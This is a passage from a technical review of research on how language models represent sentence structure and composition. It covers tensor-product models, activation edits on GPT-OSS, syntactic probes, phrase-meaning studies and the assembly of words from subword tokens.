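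### What a full stop records

A language model has many activations for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the one at the full stop, which could plausibly represent the whole sentence. At five depths in each of seven open models, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild the preceding text, word for word, from that activation alone. The decoders rebuilt every simple subject-verb-object sentence. They typically rebuilt more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of the complex sentences, which included relative clauses and passives.

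With suitable roles, the formula could replace the activation at the full stop. For complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared roles based on linear order with roles based on grammar, which described a word by the chain of grammatical relations linking it to the main verb. Linear order did substantially better. It still did better when they trained new decoders to output a parse of the sentence, so its advantage doesn't seem to come only from the original decoder's task of outputting words in order. The activation at the full stop seems closer to an ordered list of words than to a grammatical analysis.

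Because the decoders were new networks, these results show what information the full stop's vector contains, but not whether the language model uses it.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the code by giving GPT-OSS arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammatical exercises: turning active sentences into passives, past tense into present, and statements into questions. They left the activations for the instructions and worked examples unchanged, because this text never varied, and replaced those for the remaining input tokens with the formula's output at all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to generate its answer from the replacements.

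The best scheme used roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x". Its formula for each token's activation included that token and every earlier one. At "poet" in "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the formula included "spy" in a role that combined the position of "spy" (subject noun) with that of "poet" (object noun). This scheme had the highest accuracy on all six tasks and never fell more than 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS's own score, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes that included only the current token did worse, which is evidence that a single activation contains several bindings.

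Task-specific roles usually outnumbered linear-order roles, but they also did better on syllogisms, where there were fewer of them (1,772 against 1,956). On the grammatical exercises, linear-order roles did almost as well. This still differs from the result for full stops, where grammatical roles did clearly worse. The full stop may keep mainly word order, while other tokens carry more of the grammar.

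The formula adds up one contribution per word, so it can store −6 and 3 in their proper places but cannot store their product. When GPT-OSS correctly answers 7 + −6 × 3 from the replacements, the multiplication must happen afterwards, in processing that the formula has not replaced. The experiment is therefore evidence about how the model can store the parts of an expression and their arrangement, but not about how it combines those parts into a new value.

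### Editing one part of a structure

If an activation really is a sum of bindings, subtracting one and adding another should change one part of the structure and leave the rest alone. To turn the subject from dog to cat, a researcher would compute

*h* − *W*(dog ⊗ subject) + *W*(cat ⊗ subject)

Such an edit can change every number in the activation by a precise amount. Unlike patching, it needs no activation from a second run. Soulos and colleagues introduced the technique in 2020 and called it constituent surgery. It worked almost perfectly in the small networks that McCoy and colleagues trained.

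They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 attempts at each, and counted an edit as successful if the model answered as though the input itself had changed. The average success rate was 0.903. Some examples:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 0.978 |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
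| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

An edit that moves an adjective might change only its place in the word order. To test this, McCoy and colleagues built pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same word positions but different grammatical positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place shifts it from a phrase modifying the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move shifts it from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, each edit should also work on the other sentence.

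Edits matched to the right sentence succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time. In sentences with prepositional phrases, mismatched edits succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time, which is strong evidence that the edits depend on grammatical structure. But in sentences with relative clauses, one kind of mismatched edit succeeded 61 per cent of the time, so the model's roles probably depend on both grammar and linear order.

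### Changing a word and changing its role

The edits to GPT-OSS changed many activations at once. Suppose we want to change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." The formula predicts a trace of "spy" at its own token and every later token, so the full edit changes the activations of five tokens at every layer. McCoy and colleagues then repeated their experiments with local edits, which changed only the target word's activations.

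Local edits generally worked almost as well as full ones for changing which word filled a role, but their performance dropped substantially when the aim was to change a word's role. They conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity fairly localised at its own token but distributes structure more widely across tokens. Of all the comparisons, this one bears most directly on whether composition is distributed, and its results differ for the filler and the role.

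The architecture may explain why. When GPT-OSS outputs the subject of a sentence, its attention heads can copy the word directly from the subject's token. If an edit replaces "spy" at its own token in "The spy helped the clever poet", the old traces of "spy" at "helped" or "poet" may therefore do little harm. Changing a word's role has wider consequences. An edit might instead make "clever" describe the spy. If the text had begun "The clever spy", the activations at "spy" and "helped" could have included a trace of "clever". In the original they cannot, because "clever" comes later. A local edit gives "clever" a new role at its own token, but the activations around it still fit the old arrangement.

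Neither kind of edit moves the token, and GPT-OSS's attention heads still use its actual position in the text through RoPE. Full edits nevertheless moved adjectives with 98 per cent success, which suggests that the learned record of structure can override the physical order of the tokens, at least in these tasks.

A representation distributed across tokens may still depend almost entirely on a few of them, perhaps the noun that the adjective modifies and one or two others. Editing those few would then be enough. Extending the edit one token at a time would show how many are necessary. Similarly, the success of local edits to word identity shows that changing the word's own token is usually enough, but other tokens may still contain usable copies of the word's identity.

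### Testing the formula on unseen pairs

None of the results so far rules out a separate, unrelated feature for each pairing of word and role. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, the formula can give every pair an independent vector. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building an artificial encoder from random, unrelated vectors for each pair and showing that DISCOVER fitted it very well.

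A better test is to fit the formula without certain pairs and then use it to predict them. For example, the researchers might include sentences with "scientist" as object but none with "scientist" as subject. The formula can predict the missing pair if the network combines a common vector for "scientist" with a common vector for the subject role, but not if the network's vectors for the two pairs are unrelated. Tests on two encoders confirmed this. The formula failed completely on unseen pairs from the artificial encoder but did well on those from an encoder that actually used tensor products.

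McCoy and colleagues also worked out how well the formula could do by elimination. If an input contains three unseen pairs, the formula could place all the familiar words correctly even without systematic binding, leaving three words for three slots. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to place them, so a random guess is right one time in six. With *n* unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!.

The formula clearly beat this baseline for larger numbers of unseen pairs in every small network except the interleaving transformer, in the full-stop activations of all seven language models, and in GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. In the first layer of some language models, it did no better than the baseline.

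In a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, GPT-OSS's accuracy was 0.43 on arithmetic, below the baseline of 0.5, but at least 0.94 on the other five tasks. Position may affect how GPT-OSS represents numbers less systematically than it affects how it represents words. The arithmetic test was also harder because the researchers withheld three of the nine non-zero digits from each position, leaving few examples for learning the pattern.

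Success often depended on an extra penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer dimensions. Accuracy on full-stop activations from three models with five unseen pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, against a baseline of less than 0.01. The high accuracy is still evidence about the networks, because the penalty favours formulas that reuse the same vectors but cannot make a network's activations for unseen pairs match the formula's predictions. The score of 0.00 does show that a formula can easily fit familiar pairs without capturing how the network combines them.

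The researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula. All of them may have appeared in the language models' training data, so the result concerns how the models encode familiar combinations rather than new ones, which neural networks often handle badly.

### One code behind several methods

If activations have this form, several common methods for studying them should work for the same reason. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) derive four of these methods from the formula. They fit one formula to each model's vectors for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs.

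*Analogies.* Changing "actor" to "doctor" in the subject position should shift the vector by *W*((doctor − actor) ⊗ subject), whatever the verb and object, because the other terms cancel. In ModernBERT, which produces one vector per text, the shifts between matching pairs of sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to one another (1 means the same direction) and 0.94 to the shifts the formula predicts.

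*Probes.* Unbinding is a linear operation, so the formula provides a linear probe without further training. The probe approximately reverses *W*, unbinds the role and compares the result with each word's vector. On activations from the language model Qwen3-8B, these probes identified the subject, verb and object at least 98 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy of trained probes. On ModernBERT, they identified the subject 90 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for trained probes.

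*Sparse autoencoders.* The formula predicts one feature for each pairing of word and role, or 159 in total. Each verb has one feature and each occupation has two, which are the duplicates that Wattenberg and Viégas call echoes. An autoencoder built directly from the formula reproduced 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in the models' vectors.

Zhang and McCoy asked three language models to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an earlier active one. They changed that subject either by patching in an activation from another run or by adding the difference the formula predicted. The effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 across layers and token positions. Most positions probably have little effect under either method, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the average difference between the effects was also tiny.

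These derivations make the formula useful, but they are weaker evidence for binding than they appear. A code with an unrelated vector for each word-role pair would give the same analogies, autoencoder features and patching effects, because these require only that the contributions are added together. The shared word vectors in the probes are not conclusive either, because Zhang and McCoy gave their formula at least 128 dimensions for 82 words and four dimensions for three roles, which is enough for an independent vector for every pair. Their results on unseen pairs are stronger evidence. In small networks that copied or reversed number sequences, the formula's output still produced the correct sequence 94 per cent of the time on average. In three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation for sentences with unseen pairs and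 97 per cent for other sentences.

In the main experiments, the formula explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variation in the embedding models' vectors, but only 64 to 74 per cent in the full-stop activations of three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models' figures are lower because these models were not trained to represent a sentence at the full stop. The formula leaves at least a quarter of the variation in these activations unexplained, even though the sentences differ in only three words. Some of the unexplained variation may have little effect on what the model does. In one small network that reversed sequences, the formula explained 83 per cent of the variation, yet replacing the activations with the formula's approximations never caused an error.

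A linear probe can miss information that a network uses. In another small network, a recurrent one trained to reverse sequences, an ordinary probe identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time, and the probe built from the formula did so 57 per cent of the time. But when the network's own decoder received the formula's output, it produced more than 99.9 per cent of the sequences correctly, including the first number.

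### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes each token's role as given. For each of GPT-OSS's tasks, McCoy and colleagues wrote a procedure that assigned the roles, and the formula then turned words and roles into vectors. GPT-OSS receives only the tokens and has to compute that "spy" is the subject. Identifying roles may well be the harder part of composition, and the formula does not explain it. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that transformers compute tensor products.

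They chose the roles by hand so that they could study how a network encodes structure without also having to discover which structure it encodes. But a successful fit then shows only that the chosen roles are sufficient. Bidirectional roles, for example, can also fit a code that uses only left-to-right positions. For the same reason, successfully applying one role scheme to all 25 layers of GPT-OSS does not show that every layer holds the same information. Soulos and colleagues have fitted a version that learns its own roles, but to recurrent networks on a synthetic task.

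The inputs are also unusually regular. Zhang and McCoy use a single sentence template for their language models, and McCoy and colleagues generate their sentences from small grammars. A short symbolic program could solve every task they gave GPT-OSS. Ordinary writing has idioms, ambiguities and loose connections that no one can label as cleanly, and it is unclear how much of a model's activations the formula would capture in such text.

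### Are the networks symbol systems?

McCoy and colleagues use their results to argue for one of three positions on symbols and neural networks. *Eliminativists* think that theories of intelligence can do without symbols, which at best roughly describe what networks do. *Implementationalists*, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. *Limitivism*, the middle position, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks would match symbol systems only in some limit. This might be the limit of unlimited training, size or numerical precision, and McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, leave open which.

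The edits are the best evidence against eliminativism. If fillers and roles were only a loose summary, adding and subtracting their vectors would be unlikely to change GPT-OSS's answers so predictably. The researchers point out that the edits succeeded only about 90 per cent of the time, which bears on the choice between the other two positions. But some failures may come from errors in the formula. If the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, edits could fail even in a network that implemented a symbol system perfectly.

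For complex sentences, the decoder trained on GPT-OSS's middle-layer activations at the full stop rebuilt 71 per cent of sentences from the real activations. It rebuilt 96 per cent from the formula's imitations of those activations, even though it was trained only on real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real activations contain a noisy version of the code, which the decoder learned to rely on, and that the formula supplies a clean copy.

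The decoder's success with the imitations suggests that it relies on something like the formula's code. The gap between 71 and 96 per cent is harder to interpret, because the formula receives every word of the sentence along with its position. If GPT-OSS had lost an adjective by the time it reached the full stop, the imitation would still contain it. A symbol system with a limited memory could lose words in the same way, so missing words would not favour limitivism, whereas imprecise coding would. A stronger decoder could help to separate the two explanations. If it rebuilt many more sentences from the real activations, the information was present in a form that the first decoder could not read reliably.

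## What probes find about sentence structure and phrase meaning

McCoy and colleagues had to choose a set of roles before fitting their formula, from which Zhang and McCoy then derived probes. Most studies of sentence structure instead use sentences that linguists have annotated with parse trees, and train a probe to recover the trees from a model's activations.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

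In a dependency tree, the kind of parse tree that most of these studies use, every word but one depends on another word, called its head. In "The cat chases the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chases", and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, which can differ greatly from their distance in the text. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, although "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence.

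Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in activations. Their structural probe is a matrix *B* such that, for every pair of words in a sentence,

‖*B*(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖² ≈ the number of links between word *i* and word *j*

where *h_i* is the activation for word *i*. Training adjusts *B* to make the two sides as close as possible across many annotated sentences. To get a tree for a new sentence, a program computes all the distances and joins up the words using the shortest total length of links.

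In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt reports that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones. A possible reason is that if each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, two words that are three links apart have a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

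Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and ELMo, another early language model, but not for baselines such as word vectors computed without context. This was early evidence that a network trained only on plain text arranges its activations partly by grammar.

However, the distances between words don't show who did what. In both "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun, so the probe's target is the same for both sentences. Hewitt and Manning also trained a matrix to predict each word's depth in the tree. Depth shows which of two linked words is the head, but it doesn't separate these sentences because both nouns are at the same depth. The activations may well distinguish the two sentences, but neither matrix was trained to detect the difference.

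### Adding direction

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the direction from one word to the other. Their Polar Probe is also a single matrix. It keeps the structural probe's distances, but the direction of *B*(*h_i* − *h_j*) now encodes the type of link. A two-dimensional example shows how this could work:

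| Sentence | chases | cat | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat chases the mouse | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The mouse chases the cat | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both rows have the same squared distances, 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns. But a step right from the verb always leads to its subject, and a step up always leads to its object.

To train the probe, Diego-Simón's team added a second term to the structural probe's objective. The term penalises any departure from a cosine similarity of 1 between links of the same type, such as two subject links, and from 0 (a right angle) between links of different types. The trained probe compares each new link with the average direction for each type. The closest match gives the link's type, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

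They trained the probe on activations from Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 annotated English sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. To test the directions, they measured how often two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Method | Score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
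| Raw activations, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe on an untrained network | 50% |

The raw activations are a more demanding comparison than the structural probe, which was not trained to separate types of link. The raw activations score 80 per cent, probably because words of the same class cluster together, so the direction from a noun to "the" is similar in most sentences whether or not the model has analysed the grammar. Word class helps less in telling subject links from object links, because both join a verb to a noun.

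A stricter measure is the share of links for which the probe finds the right pair of words, the right head and the right type. This share peaked at layer 16 in all three models, at 70 per cent for BERT-large, 63 per cent for Llama-2 and 61 per cent for Mistral. Layer 16 is halfway through Llama-2 and Mistral and two-thirds of the way through BERT-large. The paper concludes that the subspace fully represents syntactic trees, which is too strong because even at this layer the probe gets more than a third of the links wrong in Llama-2 and Mistral.

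In Llama-2, the probe worked best with about 128 dimensions, or 3 per cent of the 4,096 in an activation. Syntax therefore seems to be localised in a subspace. It may still be spread across many neurons, since each of the 128 dimensions is a weighted sum of all 4,096 coordinates. The other dimensions may also contain syntax, which one could test by deleting the subspace and training a new probe on what remains.

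The tree is also spread over token positions, because each link is a difference between two activations. In a decoder-only model such as Llama-2, the activation at "cat" is fixed before the model processes "chases". If the difference between them encodes "subject", the model must have set the activation at "chases" relative to the one at "cat". BERT can adjust both activations, which may be one reason for its higher score.

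The arrangement also seems to be reusable. The team compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with longer versions such as "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe's space, the words of the main clause kept almost the same positions whatever came between them.

### Where syntactic probes fail

Average scores on ordinary text can hide a probe's systematic errors. Most linked words in English are close together, so a probe that mostly joined neighbours would score fairly well. A follow-up paper, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), tested both probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one factor at a time.

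Word distance affected the probes' accuracy most. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb, and a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep in the tree were also harder to detect, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than the raw activations. When the two factors conflicted, distance had the larger effect. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the most deeply nested subject and verb, but they are adjacent, and the probes found such pairs more easily than the outer ones.

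A single nearby noun could also cause errors in the probes. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", they often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. The errors were more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. Hewitt had earlier shown a few examples from BERT-large in which the subject and verb stayed close despite several nouns between them. This is compatible with the 2025 study, which found the problem milder in BERT-large than in the decoder-only models.

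The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes detect more than familiar word pairs. But Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite Maudslay and Cotterell, who found that syntactic probes did not generalise well to sentences made of invented words. Unlike unexpected words, invented words may not have a familiar part of speech.

The probes still did far better than a baseline that simply linked nearby words. Their errors may be due to their training data, which contained mostly adjacent pairs. Alternatively, the models may encode distant links in a way that no linear map can read, or not encode them at all. Language models often choose the right verb form despite a distracting noun, so they probably encode some of the information the probes missed, though perhaps not as a tree. To choose between "moves" and "move", a model needs only the subject's number,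 as in the circuit of 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do phrase vectors contain more than their words?

A parse tree shows how words connect but not what the resulting phrase means. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested whether the vectors for two-word phrases match human judgements of meaning. The study used BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models, all small by current standards. It tried several vectors for each phrase, including the average activation over its tokens, the activation at its last word, and the activation at a special token often used to represent the whole input.

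Yu and Ettinger first compared the cosine similarity of 3,345 pairs of phrases with similarity ratings from people. The two correlated strongly, especially for averaged vectors. But many similar phrases share words, so a model could do well without combining the words' meanings. Yu and Ettinger therefore kept only the 410 pairs that contain the same two words in opposite orders. People rate "adult female" and "female adult" as very similar (0.81 out of 1) but "law school" and "school law" as much less so (0.38). On the 410 pairs, the correlation often fell to about zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences raised it, but the highest correlation was below 0.3.

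Cosine similarity is a crude measure that might miss composed meaning if it takes up only a few dimensions. Yu and Ettinger also trained a small neural network to classify whether two phrases were paraphrases. Its accuracy was very high until every pair shared exactly half its words. The task then required, for instance, matching "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure" but not with "data infrastructure". Accuracy fell to slightly above chance (50 per cent), and to about 60 per cent at best when the phrases appeared in sentences.

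The models did well on a third test, which measured whether the vector for "horse ran" was closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and whether the vector for "color ran" was closer to "dissolve". However, the test had only 16 pairs of phrases and comparison words, and the vector for "horse" alone may already be close to "gallop", so a model could do well without combining the meanings of the two words.

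Averaging the tokens may destroy composed structure. In the two-dimensional example above, the positions of "chases", "cat" and "mouse" add up to (1, 1) in both sentences, because the sum discards the differences that the Polar Probe uses. A poor result for an averaged vector is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to compose the phrase. The poor results for single tokens are harder to explain this way, although the meaning could still be spread over both words.

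### Predicting a phrase from its parts

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, asked whether a phrase's vector can be computed from the vectors of its two immediate parts. This is close to the local reading of compositionality. They took 823,000 phrases from a corpus of parsed English and tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. Their most successful rule was usually

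*r*(phrase) ≈ *α₁* *r*(left part) + *α₂* *r*(right part) + *β*

with the same two weights and the same constant vector *β* for every phrase. In BERT the weights were 12 and 20, so the prediction for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs", plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus *β*. Only the ratio matters much, because Liu and Neubig measured success by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The unequal weights let the rule distinguish "law school" from "school law", although it treats every grammatical construction alike.

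The similarity scores were very high, but vectors from these models tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated phrases. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by checking how much closer each prediction was to the right phrase than to a random one, and the simple rule still did best in most cases. Part of its success is to be expected, because they represented some phrases by the average of their token vectors. Except for changes due to context, the average over a whole phrase is already a weighted average of the averages over its parts. This is not true of the vectors for the special token.

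If the models composed phrases as people do, idioms should fit the rule poorly. Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases, including idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency. The correlation between their ratings and how well the rule fit ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. Between an idiom and its ordinary match, the idiom had the worse fit only 60 per cent of the time in the best model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. RoBERTa's representation of "noble gas" was also closer to "noble" than to "gas".

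Liu and Neubig's phrase vectors are therefore compositional in the sense that a simple rule can predict them from the phrase's parts. The same rule often works even when the phrase's meaning does not come from its parts, which fits Yu and Ettinger's finding that such vectors mostly reflect the words in a phrase. Both studies used one vector per phrase, and Liu and Neubig took theirs only from the last layer, so neither rules out a richer representation elsewhere in the network.

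### Adjectives and nouns

More recently, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer with what probes can read from their activations. They used three tasks:

- **AddOne** asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
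- **PLANE** asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- **COMPCOMB** asks which of two words is closer in meaning to a noun they both contain. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is a traitor.

They tested a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger model from each of four families. The scores below are out of 100. The first two columns use weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and then averages the results.

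| Model | AddOne | PLANE | COMPCOMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
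| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

Neither greater size nor instruction tuning reliably helped, but the probe results were much steadier. Dhar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on every fifth layer for AddOne and PLANE, and compared cosine similarities for COMPCOMB. Results were consistently above a random baseline in all the models, and for AddOne and PLANE they usually peaked in the middle layers. The paper concludes that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not reliably use it to answer correctly.

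Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation, because some models probably gave the same answer to nearly every question. Five of the twelve models in the table score exactly 33.33 on PLANE. A model that always answered "yes" would get this score if "yes" were correct for half the questions, since its F1 would be 0.667 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which averages to 33.33 per cent. Three models also share a score of 78.49 on AddOne, which a constant answer would earn if it were right about 85 per cent of the time. If the models did answer this way, their high scores on AddOne are no better evidence of composition than their low scores on PLANE, and the prompts may have revealed little about what the models could do. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

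The probes could also have succeeded without any information about how the model combines an adjective with a noun. Whether an inference in PLANE is valid depends heavily on the adjective, since colours usually still apply when the noun is replaced with a broader category, and sizes usually don't. With about 60,000 training examples, a classifier could learn a label for each adjective. Comparing the probes with a random baseline does not rule this out.

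### Control tasks

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, covers 147 studies that used probes and reports that probes find syntactic information at similar rates across many grammatical phenomena. Models may encode all these phenomena, or probes may be flexible enough to succeed at most tasks.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to tell the difference in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe labels each word with its part of speech. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and relabels the whole corpus to match. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The measure of interest is *selectivity*:

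selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be only 5 points, and its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

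Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. A good selectivity score therefore shows that a probe did more than memorise words, but not that it detects grammar rather than some other property of the context.

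A suitable control for Dhar and colleagues' probes would give each adjective a random label. If the probe learned those labels as easily as the real ones, it would resemble the probe on Thorpe's local code, which can learn any grouping of objects. The Polar Probe has already passed a similar test. It scored at chance on an untrained network, even though such a network still gives different words different vectors, which the probe could have used to memorise which words usually form which links.

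### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A selective probe may still read something that the model never uses. If models relied on the trees that probes find, models with more readable trees might be expected to have better grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), using 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and measured its grammar on 67 sets of sentence pairs, such as "The dogs chase the cat" and "The dogs chases the cat". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

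The probes' scores did not significantly predict the models' overall grammar scores. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between models. Among individual types of grammar, the probes' scores significantly predicted only performance on agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. This result may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between word meanings also predicted performance on one grammatical task, irregular word forms.

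Many links in a whole tree have no bearing on the error in a given pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked whether the structural probe found the one link that mattered, such as the link between a subject and its verb, in four difficult sets. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models.

This is good evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of a model's grammar, but weaker evidence that models ignore the structure probes find. All 32 models might use tree-like information but differ in how easily a linear map can extract it. The probe may also have missed links because of a nearby noun, the error Diego-Simón and colleagues documented, while the model had the right information.

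Only an intervention can show whether a particular model uses the information a probe finds. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Tucker and colleagues, who changed activations to remove information that a syntactic probe had found. The changes could affect a model's behaviour predictably, but not consistently across models or probes.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, examined how a change at one word affects the distances between others. They used questions like these:

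- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The second subject ("him" or "he") is one link from its verb in all three sentences, so a structural probe that reproduced only its training target would give equal distances. In all 13 models Chen and Chin tested, the distance was longer after "expect" than after "see", and shorter after "think", at most layers. The extra "to" might explain the longer distance, but word count cannot explain the shorter one, because "he ate" and "him eat" both have two words. Chen and Chin suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models represent clauses in a way that resembles the "phases" of Noam Chomsky's grammar.

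The researchers then ran the model on the question with "expect", replacing the activation at that word in an early layer with the one for "think" and leaving all the words unchanged. If the models represent the clause as a unit, this should move the subject closer to its verb and further from "what". Both changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models, as did the opposite changes when the researchers patched in the other direction. The extra "to" and the form of the verb can't explain these shifts, since neither changed. The structure that the probe measures at the later words therefore depends on the activation at an earlier word.

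Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's predictions depend on these distances. A direct test would move the activation at "cat" from the subject direction to the object direction inside the Polar Probe's subspace, move "mouse" the other way, and then ask the model who did the chasing. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS are close to this test. They changed the model's answers, but they used roles chosen for each task rather than directions that a syntactic probe had found.

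## At what depth words are combined into larger units

A language model often has to assemble words from smaller pieces before it can combine them into phrases. A tokeniser might split "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al", none of which means much on its own. The model seems to assemble words mostly in the first few layers. This step is easier to study than the composition of phrases, because researchers know exactly which word the pieces should produce. The evidence on phrases and sentences is more mixed, partly because the best-known experiment is hard to interpret.

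### From word pieces to words

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the hypothesis that early layers combine neighbouring tokens into a representation of the word or name they spell, a process researchers call detokenization. Earlier studies had found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian". They had also found early-layer representations of whole names such as "Beats Music".

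Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to trace the assembly of English words in Llama 2 7B to a two-stage process at layer 1. They found the same two stages at different depths in twelve models from eight families. Models that use RoPE took one to five layers, while models that add a learned position vector took five to ten. A probe could detect from early activations alone whether the assembly had succeeded, scoring 0.94 to 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5.

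Models can assemble words from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters, with no extra training. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell only from 96.8 to 93.3 per cent, but the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 88.6 to 52.8 per cent.

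To see whether the models were rebuilding words, Yang and colleagues compared the activation at each character with each model's embeddings for ordinary tokens. They counted a word as recovered at a given layer if it was among the five closest matches for any character in the text. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51 and 97 per cent of the words. Gemma recovered most of them in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest much later.

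The team then subtracted each word's direction from the activations at its characters, from a chosen layer onwards. Starting in the early layers lowered accuracy sharply, but starting late made little difference, even in Llama. Llama therefore hardly uses most of the word information that becomes readable in its late layers. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced recovery, so attention seems to combine the characters.

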